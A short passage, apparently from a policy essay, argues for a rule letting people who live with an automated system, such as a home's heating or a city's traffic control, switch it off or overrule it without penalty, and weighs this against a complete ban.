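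A narrower rule would address the second premise directly by requiring that the people who live with such a system be able to switch it off or overrule it, and by forbidding the owner to punish them for doing so. Under this rule, the household could turn its heating back on, whatever the manufacturer wanted. Legislators would not have to decide whether the house was conscious or wait for scientists to agree. The rule would work less well for a city's traffic, where one driver's override could cause an accident for another, so a public body would have to hold the power to overrule the system. Competition would still put pressure on any country that adopted the rule alone, though probably less than under a complete ban, because owners could go on using the machines.
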